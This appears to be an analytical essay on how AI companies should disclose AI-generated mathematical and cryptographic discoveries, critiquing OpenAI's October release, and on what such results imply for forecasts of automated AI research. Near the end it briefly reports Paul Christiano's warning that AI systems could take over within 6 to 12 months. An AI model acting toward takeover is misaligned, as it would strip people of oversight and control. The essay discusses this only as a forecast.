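AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) appeared on September 29 and draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It begins by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. If a company does so anyway and obtains a proof that nobody yet understands, the group wants it to publish the following:

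- the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost, for each result
- a formal proof where possible, with a challenge file for the comparator tool, or a clear statement of what Lean has not checked
- citations to the papers that first introduced the ideas in the proof, even if the model found those ideas independently
- a readable paper, in a repository that no AI company controls and that records every later change
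- an account of how AI came to be used on each problem and, for a large release, how the company chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve.

The last item is the denominator, the number of problems "of comparable difficulty" that the system attempted. Limiting the count to comparable problems prevents a company from hiding a poor record on hard problems among thousands of easy ones. But the company decides what is comparable, and it could shrink the count by classing its failures as harder problems. Publishing the whole list of problems would be safer, since specialists could then judge the difficulty themselves.

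A larger gap in the list is that AGMAI asks only for the traditional steps (a preprint, peer review and talks) if a mathematician fully understands a proof and takes responsibility for it. A company could therefore pay a mathematician to study a proof until she understands it, publish an ordinary paper, and never mention the model's failures. Her understanding makes an error less likely, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

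### Mossel, REFORMS and the Leiden Declaration

Mossel would require much more before counting an AI discovery as scientifically valid. He wants public access to the code that trained the model, a searchable copy of the training data, the model's architecture and weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the full log of prompts and responses. Many chatbots carry summaries from one conversation into the next, so the log has to cover every conversation that contributed. Nearly all the discoveries announced in 2026 would fail this standard because no major commercial developer publishes its training data. Mossel names IBM's Granite models as an exception, since their code, data and weights are all public.

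Mossel's standard is too strict as a test of whether a result is valid. OpenAI's theorem about the zeta function holds because Lean accepted the proof, and nothing in the training data could change that. The standard makes more sense for the claim that the model reasoned its way to the theorem rather than reproducing someone else's argument. As Mossel says, the training data matter most for that claim.

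Mossel also criticizes current practice for leaving failures unreported, but his four items would not reveal them. The log he asks for covers only the work that led to the discovery, so a company could publish everything on his list without mentioning 900 other conjectures. Releasing the weights would partly make up for this, because outsiders could test the model on problems they chose. A success rate they measured themselves would be more trustworthy than a count from the company.

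REFORMS, a checklist that Sayash Kapoor, Emily Cantrell and colleagues published in 2024, has 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning in their research. They include which population a claim is about, whether the training and test data overlap, and how uncertain the results are. The question about the population would have been useful for Kim and colleagues' enzyme predictions, because their test set contained only known enzymes. But a biologist who uses Claude or ChatGPT can't answer the questions on leakage, because they don't know what is in the model's training data.

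The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (June 2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, asks mathematicians to include a section on tools and computing resources in every paper, to look actively for the sources behind an AI-assisted result, and to say so when they can't attribute it properly. It also says that press releases and blog posts cannot replace peer review. Unlike AGMAI's list, its disclosure rules apply to papers that their authors understand. It does not ask for a count of failed attempts, although Ursula Martin, who criticised OpenAI for leaving one out, belonged to the working group that wrote it.

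The table matches the main items with the parts of a discovery claim that they help to test.

| Item | What it helps to test | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof, with a statement of what it covers | Correctness | AGMAI; the Leiden Declaration, where feasible |
| Separation of training and test data | Correctness of a model's predictions | REFORMS |
| Literature search and citations | Novelty | AGMAI, Leiden Declaration |
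| Readable paper | Correctness and significance, because specialists can judge both | AGMAI |
| Prompts and reasoning | Whether the AI system did the essential work | AGMAI (a summary of the reasoning is enough), Mossel (the full log) |
| Searchable training data | Novelty, and whether the system already had the answer | Mossel |
| Model weights | Whether the success is typical | Mossel |
| Time and cost | What a similar success would cost | AGMAI; the Leiden Declaration asks about computing resources |
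| How the problems were chosen | Whether the success is typical | AGMAI |
| Number of comparable failures | Whether the success is typical | AGMAI |

### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts one week after AGMAI issued its recommendations, and said it had consulted the group and drawn on its advice. The next table compares the release with those recommendations.

| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did | Met? |
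|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Used an unreleased model and defended the practice | No |
| Search the literature and cite the sources of ideas | Promised better citations in future releases | In part |
| Write readable papers | Released full manuscripts and promised better exposition in future | In part |
| Use an independent repository that records changes | Used its own GitHub repository, with earlier versions kept public and a citation block for each paper | In part |
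| Name the model | Identified it only as the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof | In part |
| Give the prompts for each result | Gave them for ten results at most | Barely |
| Summarise the reasoning for each result | Published ten summaries for 372 problems | Barely |
| Give the time and cost of each result | Gave an average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro | In part |
| Formalise the proofs and state their status | Supplied Lean proofs for 42% of the results and warned that others could have issues | In part |
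| Explain how the problems were chosen | Gave no explanation in its announcement | No |
| Report comparable failures | Gave a total of about 4,000 problems, with nothing on their difficulty | In part |

The total of about 4,000 is the most valuable disclosure in the table, because nobody could have estimated a success rate without it. In other respects, the disclosures became less complete as the release grew. In August, OpenAI published the model's account of how it reached each of the ten solutions. In October, OpenAI again published ten summaries, but they covered less than 3% of the problems.

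Leech and colleagues report that the same ten results came with the prompts, but OpenAI's announcement mentions only the summaries. Either way, the full set would have been short, since most results needed only one prompt. OpenAI could have released the prompts with almost no effort if they were all one template with a different problem pasted in. Readers need to see any hints the prompts contained to judge how much the model did alone.

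Ten records can't support a claim about all 372 results. If an outsider had drawn the ten at random and found no undisclosed human help in any of them, up to 26% of the results could still have involved such help, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 30 records, that limit would fall to about 10%. OpenAI's announcement does not explain how the company picked its ten, so they don't establish even the 26% limit.

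The average cost also leaves much to guesswork. Leech and colleagues convert three hours of ChatGPT Pro into very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result, a tenfold range. The average also reveals little about individual papers. Constantin reports that a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, like the zeta result, fell outside the standard procedure. A loosely worded cost can mislead even an expert. In August OpenAI put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000 in total, but Willison (2026), a programmer who follows the field closely, described it the same day as less than $2,000 for each. A table with one row per result would have prevented the mistake.

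OpenAI could have disclosed the prompts and the list of problems with its announcement, because it already had them. It deserves some allowance for the rest, since nobody could have properly searched the literature for 372 problems in a week, and moving the papers to an independent repository requires someone else's cooperation.

### Objections to disclosure

A company that announces that its model proved a theorem should also report the problems the model failed to solve, because the announcement invites people to believe that the model can prove other theorems, and the company may be selling access to it. The company could reasonably ask why its model should be treated differently from mathematicians, who have never had to report their failures. A mathematician who publishes a theorem is asking colleagues to believe only the theorem. A company that wants the same treatment could publish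 the theorem in a journal and make no claim about the model's ability.

Trade secrets are a stronger reason for withholding some items than others. A model's weights are the product itself, and rivals could use detailed records of its reasoning to train their own models. AGMAI allows for this by accepting summaries. A competitor would learn very little about how to build a model from a list of problems it failed to solve, though the list might embarrass the company. Prompts are somewhere in between, but Anthropic published its prompts and data for its study of protein binders, so at least one large developer can disclose them.

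Privacy rules out publishing training data that include users' conversations. It can also limit what scientists publish from their own logs, which may contain a patient's records or a colleague's unpublished idea. Scientists can remove those passages, provided that they mark each gap and describe what was there. Without a note such as "two paragraphs of a colleague's draft removed", readers would not know that the model had help from a draft.

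Mossel points out that developers keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat its own experiment, even if it has a complete transcript. Language models also respond differently to the same prompt from one run to the next. Being unable to repeat a run matters less for a proof or a protein, which outsiders can check without the model, than for the claim that the model can find more of them. Developers could reduce the problem by keeping a frozen copy of any model behind a major announcement and rerunning it for outside researchers on request. If a model never becomes available in any form, the case for publishing the run log is stronger, because the log is the only evidence of what the model did.

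Answering thirty-two questions and providing a full archive would be a heavy burden for a doctoral student who proves one lemma with a chatbot. AGMAI sensibly aims its recommendations at companies whose models are likely to have a significant impact on mathematics. The student could name the model and the date, attach the conversation, and add a sentence such as "I tried this on six other lemmas and it failed on all of them." That would take perhaps an hour. Mossel also requires every earlier conversation that the chatbot may have drawn on, which is tedious to collect, but the student can avoid most of that work by switching off the chatbot's memory before starting.

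### Auditors with confidential access

Companies could show an auditor what they won't publish. The auditor could check whether an answer had leaked into the training data and how many attempts were made in total, a number that a company can otherwise understate without anyone noticing.

The auditor would start with the company's computing records. If the company reports 4,000 problems at about three hours each, the total should be roughly 12,000 hours. If the records show 60,000, the auditor would ask about the other 48,000. The company might have run each prompt five times and kept the best answer, or it might have left 16,000 problems out of the count. The auditor would then draw 30 results at random and read their complete logs for hints, restarts and human corrections. The public report would not need to quote any prompts, but it would give the number of problems, the number of runs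 for each, the spread of costs and the share of results with human help.

The company shouldn't choose which results the auditor reads or veto the auditor's conclusions. If the company removes anything from the report, the report should state what kind of material is missing. An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient. To address a similar problem, AGMAI recommended that existing nonprofit institutions decide how to spend the money it wants AI companies to contribute towards understanding their proofs. These institutions could also hire the auditors.

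AGMAI is not an auditor, because it advises companies and has no power to inspect their records. But its members show that people with confidential access can still criticise a company in public. They accepted confidentiality requirements and still criticise OpenAI. Hairer, for example, wrote of "abject levels of scholarship" in recent releases a week before the group made its recommendations.

### Results withheld for safety

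All of this assumes that publishing the result does no harm. That assumption fails in cryptography, where attackers can use a published method for breaking a code.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Anthropic could publish the method safely because nobody had yet deployed HAWK. Willison notes that the company disclosed a cost of $100,000 and quoted some of its prompts, one of which began "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". That prompt contains no mathematical idea, but the word "again" shows that the researcher had already corrected the model's direction at least once, which a reader could not have learned from the attack itself.

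On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on the difficulty of certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions. The main new US standards for resisting quantum computers are based on it. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026), one paper described a new attack and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. A company that wanted to publish only dramatic results might have left out those three.

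The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. For a problem of size n, this could mean about n^(log₂ n) steps. When n is 1,000, that is about 10^30 steps, far fewer than the roughly 10^301 steps of an algorithm that takes 2^n, but still too many to be practical. Outsiders therefore needed the details to judge whether the attack threatens real systems, and they had them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel also expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue switching to the new standards. Lean had already checked the proofs, so the panel mainly worked out what they meant for systems in use.

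Only a small group can do that for the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies said each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer standards were unaffected.

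Even the name of an algorithm would help attackers. The rumour of a Navier–Stokes proof led OpenAI to start its own search, and a criminal group or a hostile government could react the same way. The companies therefore had a good reason to say so little, but readers could not tell a devastating attack from a slight theoretical improvement.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026). This is considerably better evidence than the companies' word. The agency employs specialists, has no AI model to sell, and would damage its own reputation by endorsing a mistake. It is also unusually well placed to judge novelty, because it belongs to the intelligence service GCHQ. GCHQ's mathematicians invented a form of public-key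 cryptography in the early 1970s and kept it secret until 1997, so the agency may know of precedents that no literature search would find. (An intelligence service that had been quietly exploiting the same weakness would, of course, have a reason not to mention it.)

The US had briefed the agency, so it is unclear whether British cryptographers checked the mathematics themselves or accepted an American account of it. If they relied on the American account, the two governments' statements amount to only one check. The agency's confirmation, as reported, also covers only correctness and novelty, which are two of the five parts of a discovery claim. It does not cover how much of the work the models did or how many other algorithms they failed to weaken. A claim that AI can now break codes in general would need both pieces of information.

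The companies could supply some of the missing evidence without helping attackers. Each could publish a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, for its full manuscript and run log. When the companies later released the files, readers could confirm that they had not changed since December 2026. First Proof's organisers used encrypted answers for much the same purpose. A hash does not show that the contents are correct, so the companies could also let a few academic cryptographers test the attack in private. If the attack is practical, the cryptographers could create new keys and see whether the company can break them, and the company would not have to reveal its method. If the attack is only theoretical, the cryptographers would have to read the proof.

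The companies could also commit to publishing the details once it is safe. Both plan to finish their own switch to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, but banks, hospitals and governments will probably take longer, and publication would endanger anyone still using the old algorithms. The security agencies should therefore have more say over the date than the companies, which would gain publicity from an early release.

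## What do verified discoveries imply for forecasts of automated research?

If Britain's cybersecurity agency is right that an AI system has found a real weakness in cryptography that people use every day, then such discoveries are possible. But a forecast of when AI systems will do most research on their own depends on how often they succeed and how fast that rate is rising, and one success is weak evidence about either.

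### What one success reveals about the rate

If a company gives a model 4,000 open problems, as OpenAI did for its October release, and reports only that the model solved at least one, readers learn little about whether it can solve 0.1% or 1% of such problems. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^4000, or 98%, at the lower rate and almost 100% at the higher rate. The report is only 1.02 times as likely at the higher rate, so a reader who had thought the two rates equally probable should raise the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 50.5%.

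The number of successes would be far more useful. The model should solve about four problems under the first hypothesis and about 40 under the second. If it solves k problems, the higher rate explains that count better than the lower one by a factor of

10^k × (0.99/0.999)^(4000 − k)

The factor is below 1 for 15 successes or fewer and above 1 for 16 or more. If the successes are independent, a reader who used this cutoff to choose between the two rates would be wrong less than once in 100,000 cases. OpenAI's actual count of 372 would rule out both rates.

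One success shows that the success rate is above zero. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls results such as the one on unit distances an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics, and offers a fixed set of 50 open problems to help answer the questions that remain. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, AI systems had solved three of them by August 2026, mostly less interesting ones. That is 6%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 17%.

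The newsletter could only guess that OpenAI's ten results that month made up at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures the company had tried. It also reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had tried the Millennium Prize Problems without success. In September OpenAI's agents solved one of them, so even an accurate success rate can go out of date within weeks.

### Counting from a fixed list

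A forecaster can also count how many problems on a list have been solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them. It found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. The recently resolved problems included the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved in November with internal Claude models.

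Choosing the list by a general rule prevents a company from filling it with its own successes, and the 68 unsolved problems are counted as failures. But 32% is the share of problems solved. Nobody outside the companies knows how many times they tried each problem, so outsiders can't calculate the success rate per attempt. Companies also have good reason to spend most on famous problems, so 32% may overstate how often AI systems would solve the questions an ordinary mathematician works on.

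Hindsight can bias the ranking. A solved problem attracts papers that mention it, which would raise its rank unless the analyst counted only papers from before the solution. Conjectures that mathematicians settled in the 1990s may also have dropped out of discussion, which would make the earlier decades look less productive than they were. But these biases would have to be very large to explain the change, because the recent pace is roughly 70 times the average for 1992–2025. Even if half of the 32 resolutions turned out to be wrong or overstated, the remaining 16 would still be four times the old record for a full year.

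A list of problems published before their solutions appeared avoids hindsight. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), the AI-made ranking that Leech and colleagues used, keeps the ranks in each dated edition unchanged after a problem is solved. Anyone can therefore count how many problems in the October 6 edition are solved later.

Mathematicians compiled several shorter lists of problems before the current models existed. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from the evaluation organisation METR, checked five of these lists in August and found that AI had helped to solve three problems that year. It found no AI solutions on one of the lists, which contains 78 problems in computational geometry. The note called these findings weak evidence of acceleration, which was fair at the time, but most of the results that djbinder describes came later.

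djbinder found no support for some sceptics' suggestion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which would make its record a poor guide to other kinds of research. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues give almost the same AI share for OpenAI's October release (78 of 372, or 21%), although the two counts probably overlap.

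### How far does success in mathematics carry over?

Developers use automatic checks of mathematics and code to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* therefore warns that the faster progress it measured in those subjects may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

METR's August note suggests that an easy check is not enough either. METR used data collected by AI agents to look for changes in the rate of public discoveries in three areas. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used security library, disclosed six in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, 18 of them demonstrably found by AI. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited rose much more slowly. The rate of discoveries in mathematics had risen somewhat.

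In the third area, algorithms, METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series. One series tracks the chess program Stockfish, which a third party tests by having every new version play 20,000 games against an old one. Software improvements have added about 50 points a year to its rating since 2013, with no sign of a faster pace in 2026. Only one change to the program credits a language model, and that change made Stockfish 0.6% faster.

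The note lists several possible reasons for the difference. People may have spent much more on searching for vulnerabilities, or the models may be better suited to that work. AI companies may also keep improvements to their own algorithms secret, in which case public data would miss the area that matters most to forecasts. Anthropic has also restricted the help that its Fable 5 model gives outsiders with developing leading AI models.

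Laboratory checks are slow and often ambiguous, so quicker thinking saves less time there. Suppose a biology project takes one month to plan and nine months to carry out. A model that did the planning instantly would shorten the project by only 10%. The model would help much more by choosing better experiments. If the share of experiments that succeed rose from 10% to 20%, the laboratory would need an average of five experiments per success instead of ten.

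AI research falls between mathematics and biology in how easily results can be checked. A computer can score a new training method on a small model within hours, but researchers may need an expensive training run to learn whether the gain holds in a large one. A large improvement to one step can also have little effect on the whole process. METR's note cites Google DeepMind's announcement that AlphaEvolve had sped up one important part of Gemini's code by 23%, which cut training time by 1%. On those figures, that part had accounted for only about 5% of the training time.

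### Measuring AI research directly

Because a theorem is such indirect evidence about AI research, several organisations now measure that research directly. OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete tasks that its own researchers give them. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model), according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

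An overall rate like this depends on which tasks the researchers hand over. If they gave the agents only those two kinds of work, a mix of 39% checks and 61% inference coding would give a success rate of 46%. Raising the share of checks to 60% would raise the rate to 57% without any improvement in the agents. Changes in the mix can also hide improvement, because researchers who come to trust the agents may give them harder work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, so the rise from 23% to 46% may understate the improvement.

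According to the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 30 of 100 tasks were uncertain and 32 of the other 70 succeeded, the reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks also involved at least one human intervention, so a success rate that counts those successes would be much higher than the rate for unaided work.

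METR compares AI models with skilled people on a set of test tasks, most of them in software. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

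METR chooses the tasks, so the mix does not change with how much researchers trust the agents. But tasks with checkable answers are usually well specified, and a model may do worse when a colleague gives it a vague request in a messy codebase. It is also hard to convert a time horizon into a forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) points out that nobody knows which horizon, if any, would allow a company to do without human programmers.

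In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its overall progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Such an index can miss an acceleration if its tests have become too easy for the best models, or show a false one if new tests happen to suit them. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

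### The forecasts of November 2026

At Anthropic, by contrast, METR found that progress had sped up. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. Before October 2025, a combined score on many tests had risen by about 15 points a year, and since then it had risen by about 29 points a year. METR estimated that the new pace was 1.9 times the old one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

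The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario of rapid AI progress, changed its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). They used this and other data to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. Roughly, they mean the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

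| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| The project's full model, adjusted to match a factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's judgment about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how many tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now think that this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Other reactions to METR's report ranged from the researcher Paul Christiano's warning that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months to the views of many sceptics (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*).

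The agreement among the four methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of them rely heavily on METR's estimate and a third also uses data from Anthropic. METR's estimate was also surprising, since in August even the project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up factor of 1.7 or more by November. Suppose METR would arrive at such an estimate 80% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The estimate would then raise a 4% probability to only 25%. Lifland and colleagues raised their probability much further because they concluded that their model had been wrong, though they had not yet worked out why.

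The writer Ramez Naam reads the evidence differently in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares benchmark trends with records of real work at OpenAI and Google, using a stricter standard of 80% success. He converts each model's benchmark scores into a METR-style time horizon, which is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 1, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure. That implies OpenAI's agents reached 80% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. Naam also objects that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its public report, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate behind the new forecasts.

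Naam's evidence is closer to everyday research than a benchmark is, but the 80% standard makes the gap look especially large. OpenAI's agents still complete 46% of tasks roughly 15 times as long as the 12-minute tasks, which suggests that many failures have little to do with length. Some tasks may be impossible, for example because the data are missing, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. A success rate for human researchers on the same tasks would show how much of the gap is due to the agents.

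The two readings also concern different companies and different quantities. Anthropic may be ahead of OpenAI and Google, and unreliable agents can still speed up research if people can quickly recognise a good result. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. But this works only when failures use few resources and are easy to spot. A subtle error in a large training run could waste more time than the agent saved.

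### How earlier forecasts turned out

Past forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress, which counts against expecting slow progress even if the evidence above seems weak. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

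These errors are correlated, since one unexpected advance can make hundreds of forecasters wrong at once. Scoring highly on a mathematics test is also easier than replacing a research team. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. If progress also runs at 75% of the pace in their new forecast, an event they expect in ten months would take about 13 months.

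A reader who decides that an announced discovery is weak evidence should return to her earlier forecast. Most people were already underestimating how quickly research would be automated.
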